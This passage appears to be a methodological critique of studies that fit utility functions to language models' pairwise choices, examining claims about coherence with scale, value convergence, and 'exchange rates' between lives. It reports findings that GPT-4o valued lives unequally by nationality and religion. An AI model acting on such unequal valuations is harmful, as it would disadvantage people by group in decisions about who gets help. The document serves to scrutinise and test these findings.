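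Other work also finds that the size of geographic favouritism differs between models. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave ten older models 100 neutral prompts and scored how readily they committed to a region, regardless of which one. The scores ranged from 2.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 9.5 for GPT-3.5, and the high-scoring models named a region even when told the options were equivalent.

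The claim therefore holds for GPT-4o-mini under the bare question, but not for language models in general, because three of the five models in the later study showed the opposite tendency.

### Coherence and agreement growing with scale

Mazeika and colleagues base the claim about coherence on the correlation of 0.756 between MMLU score and accuracy on held-out pairs. The interval given earlier, 0.50 to 0.89, is too narrow because the 23 models come from about six developers and related models are not independent. At the extreme, counting each developer as a single observation, the same correlation would have an interval from about −0.14 to 0.97. The correct interval is somewhere between the two, but where can't be determined from the published correlation alone.

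An interval over models would need a different analysis. The researchers could estimate the trend within each model family, where training methods are most alike, and then average the trends, treating each family as one observation. Only four families in the study, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT, include several sizes. With four trends, a 95% interval extends 3.2 standard errors on either side of the average, so a convincing result would need either very similar trends or more families. The analysis should also account for the error in each model's estimated accuracy, which depends on the number of held-out pairs.

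Part of the rise in accuracy comes from models becoming more decisive, which raises the score even if their underlying order becomes no more consistent. If a model's true probability of choosing x over y is 0.6, even perfect utilities would match the majority of its 20 recorded answers only about 81% of the time, counting ties as half. At a probability of 0.9, they would almost always match.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used another test of coherence on newer models. They took 100 outcomes from the original list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write seven versions of each, from worst to best, by making a benefit larger or a harm milder. Each model compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. If a model prefers an outcome to an alternative, it should also prefer an improved version of that outcome. The score is the share of the 3,000 pairs of outcome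 and alternative in which the model's probability of preferring the outcome never falls as the outcome improves.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, but the full model scored lower than Mini in both conditions. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 60.0% without reasoning. When GPT-5.4 compared two versions of the same outcome directly, it picked the better one 99.0% of the time without reasoning, so the failures don't come from confusion about which version is better.

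Ajayi and colleagues give no intervals. If the 100 outcomes are the sampling unit, the standard error of each score is at most 5 points, so the margin of error for a difference between two models is at most about 14 points. Mini's lead is 12.8 points without reasoning and 15.7 with it. Both models were tested on the same outcomes, which should narrow the margin, so the lead is probably real.

The score is a flawed measure of coherence because it counts a flat curve as a success, so a model scores well if most of its comparisons are too lopsided for the changes to matter. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but also the smallest share of curves with a significant upward trend, 58.0%. GLM-4.5 Base has the opposite problem. The researchers read its probabilities directly from the model, so even a tiny dip counts as a failure, and it scored 10.1% although its curves rose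 almost as smoothly as any in the study. Flat curves can't explain why GPT-5.4 scored lower than Mini, though, because GPT-5.4 had fewer rising curves and flatness would have raised its score. Three models from one family are enough to show that coherence doesn't always increase with size, but too few to overturn a trend across 23 models.

The claim that models' utilities converge rests on an even stronger correlation. Mazeika and colleagues grouped each model with the four closest to it in MMLU score and measured how much utilities varied within the group. This variation had a correlation of −0.976 with MMLU score. But neighbouring groups share most of their members, so the data points are far from independent. The 23 models make fewer than five groups that don't overlap. With five independent points, the interval would run from about −1.00 to −0.67, which still indicates a strong trend.

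Noise could also explain the trend. If two models had identical underlying utilities, but error made up half the variance in each set of fitted utilities, the fitted utilities would correlate at only 0.50. If error made up 5% of the variance, they would correlate at 0.95. Capable models could therefore appear to converge simply because their fitted utilities contain less noise. To separate real convergence from reduced noise, a study could fit each model twice on separate halves of its answers, use the correlation between the halves to estimate the noise, and correct the similarities between models for it.

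Agreement between models also depends on which outcomes are listed. Most models will rank a cure for a disease above a war, and a list full of such pairs makes them look alike. Huang, Diggans and colleagues asked models to assign probabilities to 300 US airports as travel destinations, where no answer is obviously best. Llama models of different sizes, from 8 to 405 billion parameters, agreed on the five most likely airports in fewer than 13% of cases, although each model gave stable answers when asked again. Travel choices are weak evidence about moral values, but the opposite leanings on the Global North also show capable models disagreeing on subjective questions.

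Greater coherence in one context doesn't imply greater stability across contexts. Of the five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and Llama-3.1-8B the least, measured by the number of significant changes. This conflicts with the idea that stable values emerge with scale. In the country experiment, changes were significant in 33 of 60 cells for Claude and 15 for Llama.

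The average shifts in the outcome experiment don't support that order, though. Much of Claude's movement there comes from outcomes about money, because writing a Reddit post raised the ranks of those in which it owes a debt. Outside that domain, its outcomes moved by an average of 2.2 places, against 3.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. The data therefore don't show that stability across contexts rises or falls with scale, and five models would be too few to establish a trend.

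The evidence supports a narrower version of the scale claim. Among models from 2023 and 2024, a single set of utilities predicted the choices of more capable models better, at least under the bare question. It is not yet known whether their underlying values also became more alike, because no one has separated convergence from the drop in noise in their choices.

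## Which claims about exchange rates between lives survive

An exchange rate is the number of units of one good that equal one unit of another in a model's fitted utilities. In the best-known example, Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Their chart ranks lives in 11 countries from most to least valued: Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a second chart, which covers six religious groups, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. The paper's text gives no interval for either rate.

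Elsewhere in the paper, a diagram of undesirable values includes the line "1 U.S. Life = 5 Norway Lives". This would value American lives above lives in a rich European country, the opposite of the pattern in the chart. Norway isn't among the 11 countries, so the line is probably only an illustration.

### Where the factor of ten comes from

The method needs outcomes that differ only in quantity, such as saving 1, 10 or 100 people from the same country. Mazeika and colleagues fit a utility to each outcome in the usual way, then fit a curve to the utilities for each good X:

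U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

N is the number of units, and b_X is the utility of a single unit, because ln 1 = 0. The slope a_X describes how fast utility rises with quantity, and every doubling of N adds the same amount to utility.

Suppose two goods, A and B, have the same slope a. One unit of A has utility b_A. To find how many units of B match it, we set a ln N + b_B equal to b_A and solve for N:

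N = exp((b_A − b_B) / a)

For an exchange rate of ten, the gap b_A − b_B must equal a ln 10, or about 2.3 times the slope. This is also the difference in utility between ten American lives and one, so at a rate of ten the model favours saving one Japanese life over one American life exactly as strongly as it favours saving ten Americans over saving one.

How strong that is depends on the slope. If the difference between two utilities has a variance of one, the same rate of ten could come from any of these models:

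| Slope a | Gap between b_A and b_B | Picks one Japanese life over one American life | Picks ten American lives over one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 59% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 87% | 87% |
| 1.0 | 2.30 | 99% | 99% |

The model in the first row hardly responds to the number of lives, so even a slight leaning towards one country produces a rate of ten. The model in the last row has a strong preference. The text of the paper doesn't give the slopes, so readers can't tell which row is closest to GPT-4o. A study could make this clear by publishing, next to each rate, how often the model picks ten lives over one from the same group.

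If the slopes differ, there is no single rate. Suppose the slope a is 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B, and b_A is 0.35 higher than b_B. One life from A then equals two from B, but 100 lives from A equal only 80 from B, so the preference reverses as the numbers grow. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions so that the rate from A to B is the inverse of the rate from B to A. They don't state which quantities they compare.

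### How a small error becomes a large one

Suppose the gap between b_A and b_B is 0.35, with a standard error of 0.15. Its 95% interval runs from 0.06 to 0.64. Dividing by the slope and taking the exponential gives very different results for different slopes:

| Slope a | Exchange rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, known exactly | 2.0 | 1.1 to 3.6 |
| 0.1, known exactly | 33 | 1.8 to 626 |
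| 0.1, with a standard error of 0.02 | 33 | 1.7 to about 2,250 |

The gap is equally well measured in all three rows. In the second row, dividing by the lower slope multiplies the gap and its error by five, and the exponential then magnifies them further. The third row uses Fieller's method, a standard way to put an interval around a ratio, and assumes that the errors in the gap and the slope are independent. Error in the slope mostly affects the upper limit. If the slope's 95% interval includes zero, the exchange rate has no upper limit.

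All three intervals exclude 1, the rate at which the lives have equal value. As long as the slope is positive, the rate is above 1 exactly when the gap is above zero, so a study can establish which group the model favours without knowing the slope precisely. The size of the rate is much harder to establish. Estimating it to within a factor of two requires a standard error of the gap of at most 0.18 when the slope is 0.5, but at most 0.035 when the slope is 0.1, which takes 25 times as many answers.

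An analyst can include both sources of error by refitting the curves in every round of a bootstrap and taking percentiles of the resulting exchange rates. Charts should use a logarithmic scale, because an interval from 1.8 to 626 looks lopsided on a linear one.

### The direction of the preference

Even without intervals, the order of the countries is some evidence that GPT-4o's answers were not random. The five poorer countries in the chart all rank above the six richer ones. In a random order, the chance of this would be 1 in 462. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because a reader might have noticed any of several patterns after seeing the chart.

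The evidence about any particular pair is weaker. Eleven countries form 55 pairs, and a researcher who picks a pair after looking at the results needs a gap of about 3.2 standard errors, instead of 1.96, to be confident of its direction. The gap of 0.35 in the example is 2.3 standard errors, so it would fail this stricter test. Readers can't apply the test to the Japanese and American figures because the published text doesn't give the standard errors.

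The direction also depends on the answer format and on what the question is about. When Khan and colleagues offered GPT-4o a neutral option in similar comparisons, it chose that option every time. Kerche and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini tends to rank rich countries higher on traits such as safety, whereas GPT-4o ranks lives in rich countries lower. These results are compatible, because someone could think a country is pleasant to live in without valuing its citizens' lives more. But they show that neither measures a general attitude towards the countries.

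For newer models, Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to outcomes such as "1000 people from a named country are saved from terminal illness". Averaged over seven models, the utilities predicted 93.4% of held-out choices about countries and 98.6% of those about religions. This accuracy doesn't show that the models favour some nationalities or religions, because the outcomes also differ in the number of people saved. A model that valued every life equally and always chose the larger number would also be highly predictable.

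The claim about direction survives in a narrow form. GPT-4o probably favoured lives in poorer countries when it had to answer this question with a single letter. It doesn't follow that other models share this order, or that a model keeps it in every context. Trhlik and colleagues found that the order of outcomes about saving lives in different regions often changed with the task.

### The size of the rate

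Before calculating exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues check how well the logarithmic curve fits. They drop any good whose fit has a mean squared error above 0.05, and write that the curve often fits very well. This check is useful because a rate based on a badly fitting curve means little. However, the threshold applies to errors in utility, and how much those errors change a rate depends on the curve's slope.

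If the analyst fits curves to ten quantities of each of two goods, and both goods only just pass the check, the standard error of the gap between the two curves is about 0.10. With a slope of 0.5, the rate is uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in each direction. With a slope of 0.1, the factor is about 7, so an estimated rate of 10 could be from 1.4 to 71.

The check can't detect a slope that is too small, either. If a model gave the same utility to saving 1 person and saving 1,000, a flat line would fit perfectly and the good would pass, although no meaningful exchange rate would exist. For newer models, Zhou and Ackerman report a rank correlation of almost exactly 1 between the number saved and the utility, so the slopes are positive. But a rank correlation depends only on the order of the utilities, so it would be just as high for a slope of 0.01 as for a slope of 1.

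Very large rates also depend on extrapolation. The most extreme ones in the paper compare the wellbeing of 13 individuals, including GPT-4o itself, in quality-adjusted life years, each equal to a year of life in full health. The axis of that chart runs from 0.00001 to 1,000, while the chart of the fitted curves covers amounts from about a tenth of a year to ten years, roughly a 100-fold range. Any rate above 100 or below 0.01 therefore comes from extending a curve beyond the amounts it was fitted to. The ten-to-one rate between countries may not have this problem, since outcomes about lives can easily range from one person to thousands.

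The published rates also come from answers given without reasoning. Allowing a model to reason first could bring the rates closer to 1. Its answers might depend less on nationality, which would shrink the gap, or more on the number of lives, which would raise the slope. If the gap stayed the same and the slope doubled, a rate of 10 would fall to 3.2, even though the preference between single lives would be as strong as before.

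The second possibility is plausible, because Ajayi and colleagues found that reasoning made models' choices respond more consistently when an outcome got better. The NeurIPS version of the paper by Mazeika and colleagues reports no exchange rates calculated from answers with reasoning, so it can't settle the question. A study that tests this possibility should publish the gap and the slope separately, since a rate near 1 could result from a change in either.

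### How rates change between contexts

Trhlik and colleagues report that exchange rates shift by a median factor of 2.47 when the deployment context changes. Their exchange rate, which is defined differently from the one above, is |μ_A / μ_B| for a pair of outcomes, with the utility μ of "No change from the current state occurs" set to zero in every context. They calculate this ratio for each pair in five contexts, then divide the largest of the five ratios by the smallest to get the shift.

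The abstract describes these rates as, for example, how many lives in one region equal one in another. The experiment can't measure this directly, because every outcome about human life concerns exactly one averted death or one added year of healthy life, and fitting a slope requires different numbers of lives. The 2.47 also covers all kinds of pairs, including comparisons of a nuclear war with a gift of $100.

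The same problem affects the conclusion that the monetary equivalent of a human life can nearly double between contexts. Trhlik and colleagues compare the utilities of the life outcomes with the utility of receiving a sum of money, and the ratio shifts by a median factor of 1.84 for $1 million and 1.93 for $100 million. These ratios can be converted into amounts of money only if utility rises in proportion to money.

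Suppose receiving $1 million has a utility of 2.0 and receiving $100 million has a utility of 2.5. If averting a death has a utility of 2.25 in one context, it is worth about $10 million, halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. If its utility rises to 2.5 in another context, it is worth $100 million. Its monetary equivalent has increased tenfold, but the ratio of its utility to that of $1 million has risen only from 1.125 to 1.25. The published ratios could therefore understate how much monetary equivalents change. The experiment includes gifts of five sizes, from $1 to $100 million, so anyone could estimate the dollar equivalents from the released utilities.

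Ratios also become unstable when the utility in the denominator is close to zero. If μ_A is 1.0 and μ_B falls from 0.10 to 0.05, the ratio doubles from 10 to 20, even though B has barely moved. Taking the absolute value hides changes of sign as well. If μ_B goes from 0.4 to −0.4, B has changed from better than no change to worse, but the ratio stays the same. Small denominators probably explain much of the enormous spread in the upper tail:

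| Model | Median shift | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.69 | 29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.15 | 10 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.33 | 46 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2.49 | 156 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.68 | 76 |

The largest ratio divided by the smallest is always at least 1, and sampling noise alone will push the result above 1. Suppose every utility has a standard error of 0.05 in each context and the context has no effect. If both outcomes have a utility of 1.0, the largest of the five ratios will typically be about 1.2 times the smallest. If μ_B is instead 0.2, the typical factor is about 1.9, compared with the published median of 2.47.

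The main results don't include a baseline for this noise. Trhlik and colleagues ran their controls for temperature and wording in the experiment on countries, which doesn't produce exchange rates. Running one context five times and calculating the same factor would give a direct baseline. Without new queries, an analyst could get an approximate one by bootstrapping the answers from a single context.

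The factor also grows with the number of contexts. Trhlik and colleagues also report the geometric mean of the shifts between pairs of contexts, which is 1.55 at the median. If the logarithms of the ratios are roughly normal, both figures imply that those logarithms have a standard deviation of about 0.39, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.5. The 2.47 is larger because it compares the extremes of five contexts. With ten contexts and the same spread, it would be about 3.3. The 1.55 is the better figure to quote because adding more contexts of the same kind wouldn't systematically raise it.

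Context probably changes the ratios. For two outcomes with utilities far from zero, noise of the size assumed here would produce a factor much smaller than 2.47. But the 2.47 comes from other models, other outcomes and another definition, so multiplying and dividing ten by it wouldn't give a valid error range for the rate between Japanese and American lives.

The claim about size therefore doesn't survive. The factor of ten is a point estimate from one model and one answer format, and the published text omits the slope and standard errors needed to judge its precision. Repeating the same experiment might give a similar factor, but there is no good reason to treat it as a fixed property of GPT-4o.

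### What a choice between two pieces of news measures

The model only compares two observations about the world, which are in effect two pieces of news. The word "trade" suggests that the model would let ten Americans die to save one Japanese person, but the prompt never includes that choice.

News that people have been saved is also evidence that they were in danger. Hearing that 1,000 people in Switzerland had been saved from famine would reveal that a famine had broken out there. The same news from a country already known to have a famine would simply be good news. Someone who valued Swiss lives as highly as any others could therefore reasonably prefer to hear the news from the other country.

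We can divide the utility of such an outcome into the value of the rescue and the value of everything else the news implies. If a model values the rescues equally, but the other implications lower the utility of the news from one country by 0.2, the formula attributes the whole difference to the value of lives. The resulting exchange rate is 1.5 if the slope is 0.5 and 7.4 if the slope is 0.1.

This objection is weaker for the terminal illness outcomes that Zhou and Ackerman used. People die of terminal illnesses in every country, so learning that 1,000 people had one is hardly surprising. The model could still infer other things, such as that medical care has improved in a country where it was poor. It might also assume that patients in rich countries would probably have received treatment anyway, so the news makes less difference there.

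A study can separate these explanations by changing the question. One version could add that the people would otherwise have died, which removes the assumption about treatment. Another could tell the model that it can save only one of the two groups and ask which. If the rates stay the same, the implications of the news probably don't explain them. If they move towards 1, the original rates measured something other than the value of lives.

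Researchers can also describe the same people in two ways, such as "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens". A model that values the people themselves should give an exchange rate of 1 between the two descriptions. Any departure from 1 would measure the model's response to the wording, and researchers could use its size to judge how large a rate between two separate groups must be before it suggests that the model values them differently.

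The logarithmic curve is another reason for caution, because it implies no constant "value of an American life" that an exchange rate could describe. The hundredth life adds only a hundredth as much utility as the first. The curve may describe a model's choices well, and many people do respond less and less as the number of victims grows, but few people would defend that as a moral view.

### Whether the utilities predict behaviour

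Exchange rates would matter more if the utilities behind them influenced what models do. Zhou and Ackerman tested one form of this influence with a writing competition in which the prize was a promised outcome. Three language models judged each of 8,400 pairs of texts in both orders, and the majority decided.

None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant advantage for texts written for high-ranked outcomes, while a plain request for effort helped in 25. These tests could miss small advantages, because each combination has at most 300 pairs and, after the correction for 28 tests, a win rate would have to reach about 59% to be significant. The interval around the overall win rate of 51.2% is better evidence that any average effect of utility on quality is small, since its upper end is 3.6 points above chance, compared with 26.8 points for the request for effort.

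Zhou and Ackerman also tested several other explanations for the result:

- The differences in utility might have been too small. But the win rate didn't rise as the gap between the two outcomes grew, and a promise to save 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no promised outcome.
- The models might already have been doing their best. But texts written for high-ranked outcomes did no better than the baseline texts that the request for effort had easily beaten, winning 48.6% of comparisons.
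- The models might have ignored the promised outcome. But when the outcome was harmful, their texts won only 40.5% of comparisons against texts with no promised outcome, even after the researchers had removed refusals.
- The models might have needed time to think. But allowing them to reason in the essay task made no difference.

These checks are strong evidence that high-ranked outcomes don't motivate the tested models to write better. Zhou and Ackerman go further and suggest that seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern, because they don't act like desires. Whether they are a concern depends on the behaviour. A hospital administrator who favoured one group of patients might write equally good reports about all of them and still give that group the first available beds. Unequal exchange rates are dangerous mainly in decisions about who gets help, and the writing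 tasks don't involve such decisions.

However, Slama and colleagues (2026), whose work Zhou and Ackerman discuss, found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and patterns of refusal, although the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. A preference between groups could therefore affect a model's recommendation about where to send money even if it doesn't affect the quality of an essay.

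The claim about meaning is the least well supported of the three. A fitted exchange rate summarizes which pieces of news a model picks when forced to choose. No published result considered here shows that GPT-4o would sacrifice ten Americans for one Japanese person, or that it would divide resources between them in that proportion. The most direct test would have a model allocate something scarce, such as vaccine doses or a relief budget, during a longer task. Researchers could then swap the country names while keeping the number of people and their needs the same, and report how much the allocation changes, with an interval.
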